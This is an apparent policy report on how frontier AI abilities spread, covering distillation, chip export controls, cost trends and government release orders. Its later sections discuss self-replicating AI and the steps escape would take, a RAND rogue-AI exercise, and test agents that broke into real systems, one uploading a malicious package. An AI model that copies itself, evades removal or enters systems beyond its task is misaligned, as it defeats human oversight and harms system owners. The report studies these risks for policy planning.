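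A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Elbaum, whose view is closer to the official's, argues that China has far too little compute to discover frontier capabilities by trial and error, and that distillation is the most likely way around that shortage.

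Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren works at Zyphra, an American company that also trains on other models' outputs, and describes these outputs as a cheap starting point. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write similar material, and Chinese companies could hire their own experts. Epoch AI takes a position in between, guessing from patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute. That saving is large but probably too small to cancel a tenfold disadvantage.

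The claim that distillation is the main cause seems too strong, because Chinese companies have to do so much reinforcement learning themselves and Z.ai has made progress in a skill that American companies try not to teach. But MiniMax's 13 million requests strongly suggest that distillation is useful. If American companies blocked it now, Chinese models would probably fall further behind for a while, especially in new skills. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too heavily on distillation would leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

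### Doing the research independently

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese company catching up through its own research, though it may have had some help. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and published little about how it worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher.

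OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, which made it much less risky for DeepSeek to try. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke after the first one did. The effect extends beyond China and language models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

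DeepSeek also developed its own techniques, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its paper on R1 described an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from another model. This version was less efficient and somewhat erratic, but it showed that a developer could produce a reasoning model without training it on another model's outputs. It is disputed whether the finished R1 was trained on such outputs. David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Microsoft had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024.

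DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million made independent development look far cheaper than it is. The figure covered only the computing used to train V3, the model on which R1 was built. It left out research, failed experiments and, according to the September advisory, the cost of any data taken from American models. Experiments are the largest part of AI companies' spending on compute, and a follower still has to run many of its own to find out which of the leader's ideas work.

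A rival can get some know-how from the people who have it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable method. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and employees' memories. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. But researchers also spread know-how legally when they change jobs, publish papers and gossip.

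This exchange helps the leaders too. American companies read DeepSeek's papers and hire Chinese researchers. They pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

Chips are the harder constraint. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent. But Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

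A follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. China's measured lag is not much longer, at three to seven months. Chinese companies therefore seem to be working out or copying American methods very quickly. They may not be able to get much closer by following, and to take the lead they would have to make discoveries before American companies do.

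### Which leads are most exposed

A rival is most likely to close a lead in general ability through its own research, which distillation can speed up. Better security would not preserve that lead for long, because so much of the knowledge is already public. A lead in a single skill that a company sells to everyone, such as coding, is more vulnerable to distillation. Customers have to see the model's answers for the product to be useful, and a rival can concentrate its requests on the one skill it lacks.

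If a company kept a much stronger model private, as a government might want in a race for a decisive advantage, rivals could not download or query it and would have to steal it or learn how it was made. The most valuable lead would depend on security at a few companies, which outsiders rate at about level 3. Theft is the only one of these routes that could erase a large lead overnight.

Of the four routes, open release does the most to reduce major powers' lead over small states and armed groups. None of the routes gives a rival more chips to run the model on.

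### Exclusive early access for the Pentagon

Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, accepts that distillation will continue and wants the military to have a head start before it happens. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon station staff inside the leading AI companies to learn about new models months before release. If they saw a large jump in capability, the National Security Council could issue a "strategic overmatch" designation, which would give legal cover for delaying the release. The armed forces would have the model to themselves while they adapted it with their own data, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for lost sales. An executive order already provides a voluntary framework for federal access to some models up to 30 days before release. Elbaum wants a longer period, for military advantage as well as security.

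He anticipates the objection that Chinese companies would start distilling a model within days of its release anyway. He replies that American companies release new models every four to six months, so the military would be moving to the next one by the time a rival had copied the last. This works only if the armed forces can start using a model during the delay. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. A few weeks might therefore be plenty for a company already on the department's networks. Early access alone would not shorten the much longer wait a new supplier faces.

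Elbaum acknowledges that a delay could also cause a company to lose customers and staff to competitors that faced none. Some of those competitors are Chinese. If the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind and the Pentagon holds an American model back for three months, the American public would get the American model at about the time that anyone could download a Chinese equivalent. The premium would compensate the company but not its customers, who include businesses and hospitals that need strong models to find flaws in their own software. Another article in War on the Rocks criticizes the government for still not having worked out how to give such defenders access.

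The delay might not hold China back much either. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that gated releases would be a temporary setback, affecting independent companies such as Moonshot more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data. Another War on the Rocks article, like Mitre, ranks broad adoption above being first. The Pentagon could use the existing 30 days to test Elbaum's idea by measuring how many units had the new model in real use when the public got it.

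## Spread beyond the major powers: falling costs, armed groups and self-copying systems

Even if governments stopped every release, leak and theft of a frontier model, its abilities would spread because training a model to any given standard costs less each year. Training the best model costs more each year, so small states and armed groups can fall further behind the frontier even as they gain dangerous abilities.

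### Cheaper copies, dearer leaders

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Costs are rising more slowly than compute mostly because chips are improving. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. Developers keep spending more because bigger training runs have kept producing better models.

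Matching an old result gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain both trends with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy h(i) computing operations, and those operations produce an AI model with performance

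p = a(h(i)).

Better chips raise h and better algorithms raise a. As both rise, a given level of performance requires less investment, which Pilz et al. call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

In one thought experiment, a company has an enormous budget, a firm has a moderate one and an individual has very little. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the company becomes able to, then the firm, and eventually the individual. By then the same improvements have taken the company far beyond X. If everyone benefits equally from new methods, the biggest spender always reaches a new ability first and everyone else reaches it later.

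In practice the leaders also increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys much. AI is probably already close to the ceiling for writing convincing fake emails. The leader's advantage should last longer in direct contests, such as finding flaws in a network before its owner does, because a small edge there can matter a great deal.

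### The price of a billion-dollar model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. To see how quickly others could afford a model that costs $1 billion today, a planner needs to know how fast training is becoming more efficient. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. The 80 per cent range is very wide, from twofold to fiftyfold. Adding the 49 per cent gain from chips, the cost of an equally good model after t years is

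C(t) = $1 billion / (1.49 × g)^t,

where g is the yearly gain from algorithms and data.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good model, g = 2 | $336 million | $113 million | $38 million |
| Equally good model, g = 10 | $67 million | $4.5 million | $300,000 |
| Equally good model, g = 50 | $13 million | $180,000 | $2,400 |
| Newest frontier model, at 3.5-fold growth | $3.5 billion | $12 billion | $43 billion |

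With the central guess, someone with $1 million could train an equally good model after about two and a half years. It would take more than six years at the slowest rate and about 19 months at the fastest. The $2,400 figure is hard to believe because the formula leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and a fiftyfold gain may not happen three years in a row.

Other estimates are just as far apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply three- to fourfold gains per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher estimate by considering only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

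Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, which includes material written by stronger models. Some innovations work better at scale. In one experiment, a modern type of network needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times as large. Both runs were far smaller than commercial ones, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the frontier.

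Most armed groups will never train a large model, but they can use open-weight models, such as those from Chinese companies, that are only months behind the frontier. They may not need much hardware to run them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

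### Why chips are not like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are physical, hard to make and essential to the finished product, so governments can count them and control who gets them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains where the comparison fails. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not.

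If training became ten times more efficient each year, an ability that once took 100,000 chips to train would take 10,000 after one year and 100 after three, even if the chips did not improve. A satellite can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not 100 chips in a back room.

Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can track who is closest to AGI by watching the largest computing clusters, whose number stays small, but to keep terrorists from getting help with a known pathogen, it has to watch more people every year. Laws that use a compute threshold have the same difficulty. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless legislators keep raising it.

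Falling costs partly help small states. A small state can adapt an open model for its own forces, and on the central guess it could train a model as good as last year's best for less than the price of a modern fighter jet. But it would still lack the chips to run the model as widely as a major power could, and its hospitals and power companies would face attackers with similar models.

Armed groups don't need to run a model on a large scale, since one successful attack may be all they want. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes how they could use AI to pick targets from public data and rehearse a plan against simulated defences.

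### How much models help nonexperts

The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser by itself. A person using such a model needs much less skill than hacking used to require.

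Criminals were benefiting from AI well before that. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and that another was selling ransomware he apparently could not have written without it. Anthropic can see only its own customers, and nobody can count the people who do the same with a downloaded model.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that some AI models, with their safeguards removed, already beat experts on many virology tests. Toner quotes OpenAI as writing in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But answering questions about biology is different from working with living material.

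Active Site, a research organisation, tested that difference in a randomised trial in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some use AI models while the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is better evidence of the importance of practical skill than of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

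Hendrycks and his co-authors cite as a warning the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They describe its expertise as limited, but it had trained scientists and plenty of money, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed. Those failures suggest that practical obstacles used to stop even a well-funded group. The case also shows that some groups are willing to try, and a patient AI tutor might have helped Aum work out what it was doing wrong.

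### Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in both biological and cyber attacks. A cure takes much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water companies can leave flawed software in place for years, because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They treat deterrence between great powers separately, and propose controls on chips, weights and the models themselves to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

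One proposal for controlling chips, called compute security, would require sellers to get a licence for each sale of high-end chips and to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. New firmware could let a chip estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, based on how long signals take to reach it, and switch itself off if someone had taken it to the wrong country. Chips might also need regular permission from a trusted authority to keep working.

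Information security protects weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to withstand terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. This modest goal may be achievable, since outsiders already rate many frontier developers at about the level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Security doesn't stop the spread of weights that a company chooses to publish, so Hendrycks and his co-authors also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. China would have to join, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

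AI security covers safeguards in models that companies offer as a service. Developers would train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and stop it when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. A virologist with a real need could get fuller access after an identity check. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also ban customers who keep trying to get around the safeguards. The safeguards can work fairly well there, but they don't constrain someone who has downloaded the model's weights.

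### Buying time to prepare

Toner agrees that AI could make terrible attacks easier and that society is not ready for them, but she opposes keeping the models away from people indefinitely because that would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, her term for the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and that ability becoming widely available.

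A government can lengthen this period at either end. Companies can delay open releases, which she supports, and better testing and forecasting can show that an ability is coming before a frontier model fully has it. If forecasters foresee an ability eight months before it reaches the frontier, and open models match it four months after that, defenders have a year to prepare.

They could spend that year helping utilities rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and means these as examples. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI, and against natural epidemics.

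The approach has weaknesses too. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and disputes between major powers. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### A buffer of four months

Events in 2026 gave a fair test of both approaches. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April let selected organisations start securing their software first. In August, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so defenders had a head start of about four months.

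Defenders used the time unevenly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that with the new models, many more flaws were found, and much faster, but repairs did not speed up. This is a problem for Toner's argument, because attackers can still use a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed. There is little support for Hendrycks's position either, since protecting the weights of American models did not prevent a Chinese company from training and releasing its own.

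Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that if restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, the urgent task is to make society more resilient. A serious attempt to prevent that spread would require governments to license models, ban open releases and add controls as models got cheaper. If a breakthrough in training made the controls useless, a country that had relied on them would have few other defences. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that concentrating on restrictions may divert money and political attention from repairing old systems.

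Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems and could inspect them from inside. This precedent is encouraging but only partly applies to newer models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. The older tools mainly found flaws, which helps both sides, while Mythos and GLM-5.3 can also build exploits, which is more useful to attackers.

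Kapoor and Narayanan think governments haven't invested in resilience, despite its value, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, which the US federal government is bad at. Giving an order to a handful of AI companies is much simpler. Hendrycks could fairly answer that a plan that depends on an unusually competent government is no more realistic than his own.

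Four months is long enough for some defensive work but not all of it. A browser maker can send its users a fix within days, but a water company may need years to replace an old control system, and a new vaccine factory takes longer to build than any lag measured so far. Defenders have to start such slow work from a forecast instead of waiting for a frontier model to demonstrate the danger. In the meantime, utilities could disconnect their most vulnerable equipment or prepare to run it by hand.

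Some restrictions are still worthwhile when the buffer is short, provided they target a particular ability. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro and still released a leading open model. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit abilities that strongly favour attackers, since even a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one. On that view, the case for restriction is strongest in biology, where the worst outcome is a pandemic and even a few months' delay could matter. For hacking, where open models have nearly caught up, Toner's advice to strengthen the targets looks better than restriction.

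### Systems that copy themselves

An AI system that copied itself to other computers would spread without any state or group deciding to acquire it, which would be a new kind of proliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that one person could release such a system with an instruction to survive and spread. A system might also copy itself without being told to, while pursuing some other task.

A self-copying AI system would have to get its weights out of the data centre, steal or pay for other computers, start running on them and avoid removal. In April 2025, Britain's AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for these steps. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model tested succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The model could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but it struggled with identity checks and with keeping its copies running.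 AISI concluded that the models it had tested were not yet a credible threat. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. But these models had direct access to their own files and ran on a machine with room for another copy. The experiment did not test the hardest parts of self-replication, escaping from a guarded system and surviving after someone notices.

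Hardware is a serious obstacle to self-copying for the largest models. Running a copy of Kimi K3 takes dozens of advanced chips, and most owners would notice a stranger using that many. The access effect will weaken this obstacle, since each year a smaller machine can run a model of the same ability. An agent can also copy only the program that controls it and keep sending requests to its developer's servers. This takes almost no hardware, but the developer can cut off the copy's access.

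In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic described four cases involving Claude models during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real, and found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins during tests of their own models, and in June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health portal.

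These incidents show that agents can break into working systems nobody had prepared as a target, and that a company can lose track of where its tests end. They also show that an agent can cause harm by recklessly pursuing an assigned task, even if it has no wish to escape. They are much weaker evidence about self-replication. Breaking in is one of the skills it requires, but an agent that enters a system to finish a task has not shown that it would copy itself there or could resist removal. The Australian case is perhaps the most worrying for planners, because the government did not hear about it until September.

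### RAND's rehearsal for a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise about a much worse case, run four times starting in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they heard that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

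The participants argued mostly about who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against Beijing and work closely with it at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker in the first week could have ruined the response in the second week.

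They therefore asked for a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI agent, trace its origin and judge whether its release was an accident. Many thought the government would need the AI companies' help, because they employ most of the experts. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting critical infrastructure.

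All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but found that the government had no good way to do it. It would need to know which systems were in use and work with the companies that made them, including foreign ones. The participants also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and one group pointed out that officials would need communication channels the agents had not compromised. Some participants wanted to strike back at the agents, with options up to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would also destroy much of the equipment they were trying to save.

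The exercise's 50 participants were 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations and 17 current or former officials. It can't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the agents' abilities into the scenario. But much of what the participants asked for would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack, so it is easier to justify without settling how soon a model could survive on its own. The exception is a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, which all four groups wanted in place before a crisis.

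## What governments do to slow the spread

Governments have tried to slow the spread of frontier AI by restricting chips, foreign access to finished models, the timing of releases and, most recently, research that could produce dangerous discoveries. The United States has gone furthest, because American companies design the best AI chips and train the strongest closed models. China proposed its own controls in October 2026.

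### How chip controls work

A rival without enough advanced chips can't train large models or run many copies of them. Very few companies make such chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, with equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to sell controlled chips to China. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad, because foreign factories depend on American software and equipment.

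BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since late 2023, a data-centre chip has generally needed a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022 and cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At first the chip controls applied only to powerful chips that could also exchange data with other chips very fast. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a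 total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. In December 2024 the Biden administration tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, through the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

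President Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), but it has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

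Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now judges them case by case. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough chips and that the Chinese order takes no factory capacity from them. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many chips of a given type as American customers do, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2026). A third party must also test the chips in the United States before export, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The government apparently uses this requirement to collect its share, because a 25 per cent tariff applies to chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers.

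The cap is generous, since it allows China one H200 for every two that go to Americans. But Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and considered requiring buyers to also purchase a certain ratio of Chinese chips.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done in South-East Asia. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy controlled chips, wherever they operate, but renting remained a way around the controls.

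On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to restrict remote access to US AI chips abroad. The rule now requires a licence to send chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from about twenty other places, including Russia and Iran. Linked data centres count as one, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off.

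Twelve million TPP equals the processing power of about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, so a company just under the limit could repeat it in about five months, but could not train a frontier model of late 2026 in any useful time. If data centre operators know who their customers really are, the limit therefore allows Chinese companies to run small projects abroad but not to match the leaders there.

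Smuggling is the other weakness. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on. Congress is investigating Megaspeed, a company that reportedly did $12 billion of business with Nvidia and may have sent some of Nvidia's chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told lawmakers in December that he had been unaware of any diversion through Megaspeed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

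The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so this would equal roughly a million H100s. If the estimate is anywhere near right, a great many chips have got past the controls. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests that renting chips mattered a good deal too.

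### How much time the controls buy

There is no reliable public count of China's AI chips, let alone of how many it would have had without the controls. The Federal Reserve's estimate that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent at least allows a rough calculation. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by g each year. The follower can match today's leading model after

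t = ln k / ln g years.

Here k is about 5.3. If g is 10, Epoch AI's central guess, China would need about nine months. It would need about five months if g is 50, and about a year and a half if g is 3.

These estimates of the controls' effect are probably too high. The formula assumes that China's compute doesn't grow and that its companies learn nothing from American models. It also attributes the whole gap to the controls, though American companies would have outspent Chinese ones without them. On the central guess, the controls therefore delay China by some months, perhaps fewer than nine. The controls also limit how many copies of a model China can run once it has one, an effect the formula leaves out.

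Supporters of the controls can point to DeepSeek's founder, who called the chip ban a bigger problem than money, and to PLA units that still ask for Nvidia hardware. Critics answer that every sale Nvidia loses to the controls goes to Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Scarcity may also have pushed companies such as DeepSeek to use their compute more efficiently. Huang also argues that America gains if the world's AI systems are built on American technology.

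The two sides disagree mostly about what China would do if it could buy American chips freely. If it would stay dependent on Nvidia, the controls sacrifice a source of American influence. The H200 offer partly tested this. Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy the chips, which suggests that it wants its own whatever Washington allows. But the offer came after three years of controls, which had already given Chinese leaders a reason not to rely on American suppliers.

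A guaranteed market helps Chinese chipmakers less if controls on chipmaking equipment keep them from getting the machines they need to supply it. So for the next few years the controls probably delay China more than they help it, but over a decade that is much less certain. Switching between bans and sales may be the worst policy, because China gets some of the chips and is reminded each time that the supply could stop.

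### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with hardware until June 2026. The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), issued in January 2025, included a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The June 2026 order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models took effect within hours. By several accounts, it was the first export control aimed at specific models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

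Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have jailbroken it, or found a way around its safeguards. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to a source in an Axios report summarised by Demir (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a written order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

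The order covered foreigners inside the country because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. But Anthropic had no practical way to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain the threat in any detail, and most of what is public about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to be worried about a single narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned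 that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

The source quoted by Axios said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials either learned something new within three days or changed their minds about what they already knew. Reuters described a broader concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. That concern is reasonable, but it applied as much on 9 June as on 12 June.

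The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols and releases for these and future models. The last commitment is the most important because it gives officials a say over models that did not yet exist. The others are close to what Anthropic said it was already doing. The public terms do not show how anyone fixed the flaw in Fable 5, if there was a serious one.

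Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The order's speed made it look arbitrary, and it came while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

The shutdown also weakens the later accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because customers could not use Fable 5 for about half of the five weeks between the two launches.

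### Review before release

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed a much less restrictive one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber skills. Officials and developers choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems early. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

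In June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, only some employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This saves reviewers from testing a version that will change, but they see a model only after its developer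 has spent the money and planned the launch.

Smaller developers objected to the secrecy, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They can't tell whether their models are covered or how to become a trusted partner. This matters commercially because early access to the best model is valuable to a security company or a bank.

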